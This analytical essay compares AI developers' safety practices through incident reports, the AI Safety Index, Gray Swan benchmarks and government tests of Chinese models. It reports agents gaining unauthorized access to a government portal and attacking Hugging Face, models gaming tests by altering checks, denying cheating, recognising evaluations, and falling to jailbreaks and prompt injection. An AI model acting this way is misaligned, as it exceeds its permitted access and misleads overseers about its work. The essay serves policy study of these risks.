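Critics reply that most of the pauses followed failures, some of which the companies were slow to notice. The office of US Representative Casar published a letter to Anthropic making this case. By Anthropic's account, its earliest incident occurred in April and went undetected for about three months. The company began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic has conceded part of the point, writing that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

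Anthropic's August risk report also revealed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months ending in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The public learned of this because Anthropic had promised to publish such reports, which counts in favour of that promise. But the company lacked a basic safeguard on some of its own work while presenting that safeguard as part of its protection against catastrophe.

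OpenAI's worst delay was in telling the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorized access to a government health statistics portal in June. Australian officials disclosed the intrusion in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long to inform the Government", according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The intrusion happened a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI might have prevented that attack if it had noticed the intrusion and acted at once.

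OpenAI has reviewed its models' activity since July and has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions linked to its agents. The number is partly a sign of diligence, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents, but it also shows how much OpenAI had missed. The pauses limited further harm, but the victims of the earlier incidents had depended on monitoring that covered only part of the companies' work.

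### Resignations and the case against trial and error

Several researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 with public warnings. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised that the advertisements would not influence the chatbot's answers, but she expected it to abandon that promise for the sake of revenue, Tech Brew (2026) reported. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the leading labs, including OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives".

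David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is more informative because, in three and a half years there, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier models and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. He explained his decision in *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, published in The Atlantic on 3 October. His complaint resembles Jan Leike's in 2024, but he put more weight on the company's method than on its priorities.

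Under what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards in response. Robinson argued that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted AI developers to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. He doubted that rules alone would achieve this, because he thought the confidence that makes such companies succeed also makes them assume they can solve problems as they come up.

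Trial and error worked reasonably well while models were weak. Users find faults that no laboratory test would reveal, and a chatbot's mistake in 2023 rarely did much damage. The method becomes dangerous once a single failure can do irreparable harm. The events of 2026 fit Robinson's description, since OpenAI strengthened its defences after July and another model got past them in September. But OpenAI has a partial answer to Robinson, because it contained the September incident quickly and then closed weaknesses it had not known about.

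The comparison with nuclear power is limited because engineers understand fairly well how a reactor can fail, but nobody can reliably confirm that an AI model will behave well when unobserved. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, Robinson accepted this and asked for new science to close the gap before companies build significantly more capable systems. That amounts to a pause of unknown length, much longer than any the companies have tried.

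OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators. Robinson resigned within days of the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, so he had recent examples of both practices and still thought the company was not careful enough. He disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm but said the decision to speak out was his own. None of the published quotations from his essay accuses OpenAI of breaking a particular rule. His testimony supports a judgement about how the company works, which people who stayed may not share.

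### The three dismissed researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the time Robinson left. OpenAI first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to AFP's report in The Standard, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The matter partly involved an outside organization that evaluates AI models.

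The researchers then published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. They feared the dismissals would discourage colleagues from speaking openly.

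OpenAI answered on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. It did not describe the additional breach, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

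Outsiders can't tell who is right. All three had publicly criticized AI development in September. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he could say so. Their criticism makes the timing look suspicious, but OpenAI had tolerated it for at least a few weeks. A company may also have good reasons to control what its staff share with outsiders, especially when the material describes security weaknesses.

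Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could make its staff more cautious with outside evaluators, who depend on employees to tell them where to look. The researchers had urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent assessors work inside the company. It did so on 16 November, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover conversations with employees, dispute resolution and publication of findings.

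## How far safety practice varies among Western developers

In 2025, xAI released two models whose test results exceeded a limit in its own safety framework. In April 2026, Anthropic's product teams paused most new features while many of their engineers worked on security. Examples like these suggest that Western developers differ considerably in how careful they are. But critics and reporters choose which examples to pursue, so a fair comparison has to ask the same questions about every company.

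The AI Safety Index comes closest to measuring how much safety practice varies among Western developers. In its July 2026 edition, Anthropic scored 2.66 on a scale from 0 to 4.3, while xAI scored 0.65 and the French company Mistral scored 0.33.

### How the Index works

The Future of Life Institute selected nine companies, six Western and three Chinese. It consulted Arena, a public leaderboard, in April 2026 to see which companies had the most capable models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which may explain why it included Mistral for the first time.

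The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators. Each indicator covers a specific practice or result, such as whether outside experts test a model before its release. The indicators belong to six domains:

- risk assessment (6 indicators), which covers tests for dangerous abilities by the company and by outsiders
- current harms (9), which covers results on safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use
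- safety frameworks (4)
- existential safety (4), which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- governance and accountability (4), which covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers
- information sharing (10), which covers disclosure, voluntary commitments and the company's stance on regulation.

The staff used company documents, press reports, outside research and a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered the survey, but xAI and Mistral did not.

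Seven specialists in AI research and governance then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each reviewer graded only the domains closest to their field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. They graded against fixed standards, so every company could have received an A. Each domain grade was the average of the reviewers' grades, and a company's overall grade was the average of its six domain grades.

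| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | D- |
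| Overall score, July 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Overall score, December 2025 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 1.10 | 1.17 | Not graded |

The overall scores are more useful than the letter grades. The institute gave OpenAI a C in its tables and a C+ in the text of the same report. The C is probably correct, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also gives that grade. A C+ is normally worth 2.3 points and a B- 2.7. The institute seems to round down, since it gave Anthropic a C+ for a score much closer to 2.7. OpenAI therefore dropped a grade by losing 0.03 points. xAI's F is similarly close to the boundary, because a D- is normally worth 0.7.

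No company in the table has a higher letter grade in any domain than a company to its left, so the averages don't hide a company that does well in one domain and badly in another. Ranking the six companies only on current harms, or only on safety frameworks, would give the same order, apart from ties. The only exception is in risk assessment, where the institute placed OpenAI slightly ahead of Anthropic, but the difference was too small to affect their letter grades.

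### What the leaders do that xAI and Mistral do not

The widest gap is in governance and accountability, where Anthropic received a B and both xAI and Mistral received an F. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies of the nine to have published a whistleblowing policy, which tells employees how to report a danger and protects them from some kinds of retaliation. These policies matter because outsiders often depend on employees for evidence, as they did when OpenAI compressed its tests of GPT-4o into a week. The reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable but marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of the company. They disagreed about Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation, so its F probably reflects missing evidence more than known misconduct.

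On current harms, the reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to generate sexual images of children on a large scale and to "nudify" people, including minors. Mistral did much worse than most of the other companies on safety benchmarks. The better companies also face serious legal cases. OpenAI and Google face lawsuits alleging that their chatbots contributed to suicides, and the reviewers mentioned a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. These failures are weak evidence of how a company would handle a model that could help make a weapon, but they show whether the company responds when its safeguards fail in ordinary use.

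The differences in risk assessment are smaller but bear more directly on the safer-hands claim. If a finished model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, testers still don't know whether it has the knowledge to do so. The leading companies therefore also test "helpful-only" versions, which have not been trained to refuse, with extra tools that a determined user might add. They document these methods, arrange for outsiders to test their models and pay people who report flaws. xAI tests for some dangerous abilities, but one reviewer found "gaping holes" in its work, including a lack of data on whether its models could automate AI research. Mistral offered little or nothing to assess.

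The reviewers also looked at who can act on a bad result. They credited Anthropic for having a Responsible Scaling Officer and outside reviews. xAI's framework didn't name anyone with authority to decide, or any group to advise on, audit or oversee the decision, so the reviewers considered its thresholds "effectively non-binding". That description fits the two releases above xAI's limit in 2025. The reviewers' evidence predates the stricter framework that xAI put into effect on 30 June 2026. Mistral had published no framework.

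xAI was not behind on every point. Anthropic was the only company to publish both its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and a detailed description of how its models should behave. OpenAI published only the description, and xAI published some of its system prompts. Google, Meta and Mistral published neither. Google still received a much better grade than xAI for information sharing, because the domain covers eight other indicators.

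The companies' approach to regulation also affected their grades in that domain. The reviewers credited Anthropic with generally positive engagement and criticized OpenAI for opposing SB 53. They noted that Google's conduct on policy was "largely uncooperative" despite the public warnings of DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. They also contrasted Elon Musk's personal support for SB 1047 with xAI's silence on most regulatory questions. Mistral was the most dismissive of the risks from frontier AI.

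### Gaps that the leaders share

The companies' grades differ least on existential safety. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+, and the reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of the top three. These three scored above the rest because they do more safety research and support outside researchers. A supporter of the safer-hands claim could therefore say that Western labs are fairly alike where it matters most, but would also have to accept that none of them is ready.

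Even in risk assessment, the leaders had neglected some of the same work. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company had run a human uplift trial, which compares volunteers with and without the model's help, on the flagship model that the reviewers graded. Hardly any company obtained a fully independent review of its evaluations. To its credit, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, and it acknowledged that it had finished those tests only after a period of "broad internal use" by its staff.

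### A wider gap since December 2025

The gap between the best and worst American companies has grown. When the institute released its previous edition, Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that the top performers were pulling ahead. Anthropic led xAI by 1.50 points then and by 2.01 points in July 2026. Anthropic did not improve over that period; the top three companies' scores all fell slightly, while xAI's fell by 0.52 points.

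xAI may have fallen partly because it failed to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time since the first edition of the AI Safety Index. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), xAI's grade fell from D to F in governance and from C to D in information sharing. A missing survey particularly hurts a company's grades in those domains, because 16 of the questions concern whistleblowing and another indicator is whether the company answered at all. xAI also did worse in risk assessment and safety frameworks, where the missing survey is a less obvious explanation. Meta, which did answer, gained 0.22 points and overtook xAI.

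The institute published its previous winter edition on 2 December 2025 but had not published a winter 2026 edition by 4 December 2026. The July scores are therefore the latest, and they predate the disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face, both of OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's suspension of new releases. Those events could widen or narrow the gaps between the top companies, but they give much less reason to expect that xAI or Mistral has caught up.

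### How far to trust the ranking

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume they are truthful. It also cannot assess some important precautions, such as spending to protect model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. A secretive company would therefore get a low score even if it took good care of its models. The scoring favors companies that write well about their safety work, which probably helps Anthropic because it publishes a great deal.

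Another weakness is that the reviewers have discretion in how they grade. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the seven reviewers broadly agreed or one severe grade pulled an average down. Small differences, such as the 0.27 points between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are therefore not very informative, though a difference of two points is much harder to attribute to one reviewer's taste.

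The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Index, also has a cause, which is to reduce large-scale risks from technology. *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), its newsletter, presents the Index alongside policy news and the results of the institute's "Keep the Future Human" contest. Some of the reviewers hold strong views too. David Krueger of the University of Montreal called the companies' lack of credible safety plans "scandalous", according to the institute.

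Harsh reviewers would lower every company's grade, but they would create a false gap only if they were harsher on some companies than on others. The indicators most open to suspicion of uneven grading are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. If every indicator in information sharing counted equally, these two would make up a thirtieth of the overall score, or at most 0.14 points. Adding 0.14 points could raise xAI from an F to a D-, but would leave it far below Anthropic. The gap also doesn't depend on the existential safety domain, where a campaigner's priorities might matter most. Grades differ least in that domain, so removing it would widen the gap between the top and the bottom.

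Mistral objected that the Index does not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify. The objection is partly fair, because a developer cannot monitor or block the use of a model that runs on someone else's computer, and it should not lose marks for not doing so. But Mistral can still test its models before release, protect whistleblowers and publish the framework it promised at Seoul. Testing is arguably more important for an open model, because the developer cannot recall it.

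### Other rankings

SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, also rates companies' safety frameworks and updated its ratings in July 2026. Its ratings are a poor independent check on the Index, because the institute took its four framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, and its own reviewers did only the scoring. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies 65 weighted criteria to 12 published frameworks in the same four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Its criteria draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Both exercises assess what companies have written, so a company can earn marks for a rule it later breaks.

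The Foundation Model Transparency Index is more independent but narrower. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score how much each company discloses about its main models, from training data and computing power to the models' effects after release. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95. xAI and the image company Midjourney shared the lowest score, 14, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle.

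The fall in the average is weak evidence that individual companies became more secretive. The researchers added new indicators in 2025, including some on how companies acquire data and monitor their models. They also graded several companies for the first time, including xAI, whose score of 14 points pulled the average down. The spread between companies in the same year is more reliable, because the researchers graded them all on the same indicators.

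xAI comes out badly in both rankings, which makes it less likely that the Future of Life Institute's priorities explain its low score. IBM is a useful warning against treating transparency as safety. It had the highest score for disclosure, yet METR found no frontier safety framework from IBM by December 2025. A company can describe its training data fully without having decided which dangerous abilities would stop a release.

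### Cheating and hijacking in Gray Swan's tests

All these rankings rely heavily on documents. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security and safety, compared the behaviour of the models themselves in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on 1 December 2026. Two of the tracker's 17 benchmarks have produced especially large differences between models.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests AI agents for reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task. NIST, the American standards agency, describes reward hacking as a problem that developers have to design their training tasks to prevent. For example, an agent asked to repair a program until it passes a set of checks might instead alter the checks so that the broken program passes. The benchmark's tests allow similar shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from information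 stored near the task. An agent that takes such shortcuts at work can report success on a job it has not done.

The other test measures vulnerability to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the model has to process. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarize an email that contains a hidden instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. The model fails if it follows that instruction. Gray Swan measured how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts.

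| Test | Model | Developer | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Reward hacking | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Reward hacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |
| Prompt injection | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% |
| Prompt injection | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.5% |
| Prompt injection | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64.7% |
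| Prompt injection | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% |

Most of these figures come from the news site iAfrica, but the Kimi figure comes from Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven best results on reward hacking, while open models from Nvidia and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Moonshot, were among the worst. Anthropic's models came close behind Google's on prompt injection.

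The prompt injection figures measure whether at least one of 15 attempts succeeded. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, Nemotron's 94.3% would mean that about one attempt in six succeeded, and Argon's 2.3% that about one in 650 did. Nemotron is therefore less vulnerable to a single attempt than its score suggests, but real attackers can usually try more than once.

A company's general reputation for safety is a poor guide to how a particular model behaves. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did about as well on reward hacking as their positions in the Index suggest, but Google did worse. It ranks third, far above xAI, yet Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than Grok 4.7. Flash belongs to a cheaper and faster line of models, so Google may have put less effort into its behaviour, but people use cheap models for a great deal of work. Google's Argon and Carbon were the best at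 resisting prompt injection, but that test measures something different. A model can reliably ignore a stranger's instructions and still take a dishonest shortcut when its own user gives it a hard task.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may still cheat despite their low rates. In mid-2026, UK AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. It had tested only models from these two companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to CyberScoop. In a well-known case in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, as IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* points out. The December tests used newer models, and OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem since July.

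The newer models may also recognize tests more easily. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew it was being evaluated than for GPT-6 Astra, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in real use. The reward hacking benchmark also has only 25 scenarios. These doubts apply most to the difference between 0.8% and 4.1%, and hardly affect the conclusion that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat often, since those models did so even when tested.

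Gray Swan has commercial ties to some of the companies it ranks. It names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the organizations that trust its services, and it tests models for developers before release. Developers who use its tools may have learned to defend against its methods. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The results partly support this, because Google had the worst reward hacking figure in the table, and Nvidia, which helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks, had the worst prompt injection figure.

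### Whether any Western lab will do

These differences are too large for the uniform version of the safer-hands claim to hold. They remain large even without Mistral, which is small and may owe its place in the Index to geography. Anthropic and xAI are both American companies that train frontier models, yet their scores differ by almost half the Index's scale. If the United States led in AI with xAI in front, advanced AI would be in the hands of a company that received an F for governance and has released models above its own safety limit.

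In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind led the Index and had some of the most capable models, so a supporter of the claim could reasonably argue that the companies with the best chance of leading also have the best safety practice. But that argument only supports particular companies, not the idea that any Western lab will do. The order can also change quickly. xAI was ahead of Meta in December 2025 and well behind it seven months later, and nothing prevents a careless company with enough chips from catching up in capability.

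Limits on chip sales to China, which Amodei defended in January 2025, help all American developers against Chinese rivals, xAI as much as Anthropic. A government that wants a careful company in the lead would also need a policy that treats developers differently according to their conduct. One example is the compulsory outside testing that Amodei proposed in June 2026, which would come with a power to block releases.

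## Whether the lapses count against a comparison with China

Few advocates of the safer-hands claim need every Western lab to be careful. Most of them need only the comparative version, that Western developers are on the whole safer than Chinese ones. Critics often treat the record of lapses as an answer to this version too. Their argument has four steps:

1. Leading Western labs broke, weakened or were late with many of their safety promises.
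2. Nobody can rely on a company with such a record to build dangerous AI safely.
3. Nobody can therefore rely on Western labs to build it safely.
4. The safer-hands claim is therefore false.

The first step is well supported. The second is too sweeping when applied to a company that published a report three weeks late, but it is hard to deny the milder claim that such a company needs outside checks. If the third step follows, it contradicts the absolute version of the safer-hands claim, that Western labs are safe enough to be left in charge.

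The lapses do not contradict the comparative version of the claim, because a company can be unreliable and still be safer than its rival. To reach the fourth step, critics need the further premise that Chinese developers are at least as careful as Western ones. That premise is about how developers test, restrict and report on their models. It does not cover what the Chinese government would do with advanced AI, which would remain an open question even if a Chinese lab were very careful.

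### What a list of lapses leaves out

Counting broken promises distorts comparisons between companies, because a company can break only the promises it has made, and critics can list only the breaches they learn of. The table shows four invented companies in a world where a careful developer would take ten precautions. Companies A and D promised all ten, and B and C promised none.

| Invented company | Promises made | Precautions taken | Promises broken | Breaches outsiders know about |
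|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 4 | 6 | 1 |

Company A has the most known lapses, although it takes more precautions than B or D. B has no known lapses because it promised nothing. D broke twice as many promises as A, but fewer of its lapses are known, perhaps because its employees don't talk to reporters. C also has no known lapses and is the most careful of the four, so a company's silence is not evidence of carelessness either.

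Real Chinese developers resemble more than one of these companies. By the end of 2025, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI had not kept their Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, while DeepSeek and Alibaba had never made that promise.

Counting only broken promises also rewards companies for promising less, as xAI did when it removed its numerical limits. A fairer method is to compare the precautions each company takes, whether or not it promised them.

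### Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index comes close to that method, because its reviewers graded Western and Chinese companies against the same fixed standards. The July 2026 edition covers the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud, which makes the Qwen models.

| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
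| Current harms | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- |
| Overall score, July 2026 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Overall grade, December 2025 | D | D- | D |

The six Western companies average 1.54 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. The gap of 0.80, a little less than a full letter grade, supports the comparative version of the claim. Without Mistral, the only European company, the gap widens to 1.04. Anthropic, the highest-scoring Western company, is 1.78 ahead of Z.ai, the highest-scoring Chinese one, and that may be the more relevant figure for a claim about who leads.

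With so few companies, though, the gap between the averages could be partly due to chance. Of the 84 possible groups of three from the nine companies, 10 (about one in eight) average 0.74 or less.

The Western scores span 2.33 points, from Anthropic to Mistral. The difference between the Western and Chinese averages accounts for just over a fifth of the variance among the nine scores, and the rest comes from differences among companies on the same side. Someone who knew only that a developer was Western would therefore know fairly little about its score.

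Two Western companies, xAI and Mistral, score below both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and Mistral also scores below DeepSeek. The Western company scores higher in 13 of the 18 possible pairings of a Western company with a Chinese one. These scores support a claim about averages, or about the top four American companies, but not a claim that a Western developer is always the safer choice. The Future of Life Institute calls inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one", since one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed. That fairly describes the bottom of the table, but the top four companies are all American.

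The difference between Chinese and Western companies almost disappears in current harms, where companies get little credit for writing good policies. The letter grades there, converted to points, average 1.37 for the Chinese companies and 1.23 for the Western ones, a difference small enough to come from rounding. The reviewers found Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results stronger than they had expected. They also thought the company had responded properly after one of its AI agents acted without permission.

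The Chinese companies fall furthest behind in risk assessment, where all three received an F. These grades depend on actual tests, so broken or missing promises do not explain them. The grades may reflect missing information, since only Z.ai of the three answered the institute's survey, and Chinese companies may test more than they disclose.

To close a gap of 0.80, however, each Chinese company would have to gain a total of almost five grade points across the six domains, for example by moving from an F to roughly a C+ in two of them. Hidden work on that scale is possible but can't be assumed. The Index is good evidence that the leading Western developers disclose more of their safety work, but weaker evidence that they do more safety work.

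### Tests of Chinese models

Outsiders can test a model even if its developer publishes nothing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing institute within NIST, has tested several Chinese models.

CAISI reported the largest difference in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its restrictions, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents based on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

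The American government had an interest in this result. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the findings as proof that "American AI dominates". Slanted presentation can't explain a difference of 94% to 8%. But all the American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest scorers in the Index, so we can learn little from the test about how DeepSeek compares with xAI or Meta.

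A newer Chinese model did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its safeguards mixed:

- It refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
- It never refused when testers asked it, as an agent, to develop working attacks on known software flaws in 10 tasks.
- It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones.
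- None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it. When CAISI's automated system devised new ones, it resisted them better than other open models but less well than closed American models.

The setup probably favoured the American models. CAISI tested them as the public gets them, with the developers' filters in place. But it ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add to its online service. CAISI acknowledges that testing the online service might have given different results.

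On the other hand, Z.ai released the weights, so a criminal can run the model the same way and can also retrain it to stop refusing. The test therefore measures the danger from GLM-5.2 reasonably well, but it doesn't fully measure how carefully Z.ai runs its own service. Some Western developers also release weights, as Meta did with Llama and Nvidia with Nemotron.

In late 2025 Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, wrote that the group had easily obtained dangerous instructions from two online services, DeepSeek's website and Alibaba's chatbot. It used a simple jailbreak that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier and that OpenAI had long since blocked. These were informal trials by a critic of Chinese AI policy, without a count of failed attempts, but they make it less likely that the missing filters explain CAISI's results for DeepSeek.

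In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The institutes compared its skill with that of American models whose filters they had switched off, so the test shows a weakness in Moonshot's safeguards but does not measure how they compare with American ones.

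Kimi K3 was also less skilled, reaching step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Weak safeguards do less harm on a weaker model, but this protection may not last long. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier in overall ability.

In 2025 Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety research firm with no obvious reason to flatter American companies, began monitoring models from 15 leading developers around the world. Only 40% of the models scored above 80 for their safeguards, and 20% scored below 60. Only OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families stayed above 80 in every test, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. The other developers included Google, so the result separates two American companies from everyone else, Western or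 Chinese. Gray Swan's December 2026 tests likewise put some Chinese models near the bottom for cheating or hijacking, alongside models from Google and Nvidia.

More recently, Concordia AI reported in a May 2026 headline in *AI Safety in China* that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In an August headline, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Neither headline compares the two countries.

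CAICT, a Chinese government-linked institute, also found problems. In July 2025 it published tests of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, rating nine as medium risk and four as lower risk. But CAICT made most of its reported results anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Critics therefore can't add any failures in those results to a particular company's record.

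OpenAI and Anthropic did better overall than the Chinese developers at resisting misuse in the tests. The tests provide little evidence about most other Western companies, or about how any developer handles its models internally.

### Chinese promises and legal duties

A group of Chinese developers signed China's own AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, but little is publicly known about whether they kept them. METR and The Midas Project reviewed only the promises made in Seoul.

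Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had no published framework in July 2026, but the Index raised their grades in that domain slightly because they had signed relevant commitments. One reviewer dismissed those commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". It is therefore unclear whether the Chinese signers kept their commitments, broke them or promised too little to be held to anything.

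Chinese companies also have legal duties where American ones long had only voluntary promises. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes a system that requires models to be registered and tested, supported by technical standards. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls the Chinese rules the most extensive and detailed in the world. The Future of Life Institute wrote in December 2025 that requirements to label AI-generated content and report incidents gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" on some indicators.

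These duties complicate the comparison because a record of promises mostly leaves out how Chinese companies behave, whether well or badly. A Western company gets credit for reporting an incident voluntarily, and if it promises to report and fails to, that is recorded as a lapse. A Chinese company that reports to its regulator gets no such credit because the law requires the report, and if it fails to report, the regulator may deal with the matter in private.

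The rules also cover different dangers. Sheehan notes that the early rules were meant to control how AI spreads information online. He also notes that technical research on frontier safety is newer in China than in the United States. A company can pass a test for forbidden political content without knowing whether its model could help someone make a weapon. The Index's reviewers said the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected the regulatory environment. They called deferring to the government on the most extreme risks "complete passivity".

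The China Media Project goes further and doubts that regulation has made Chinese models safer at all. It argues that companies and provincial governments often put growth ahead of safety, as they put it ahead of environmental rules in the 1990s and 2000s. Its jailbreaks support the narrower point that a heavily regulated company can still have weak safeguards.

More recent events suggest that Chinese developers sometimes exercise restraint. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. By November, Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot had done the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without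 the weights. In August, before the proposal, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organizations about flaws in their systems before releasing GLM-5.3's weights.

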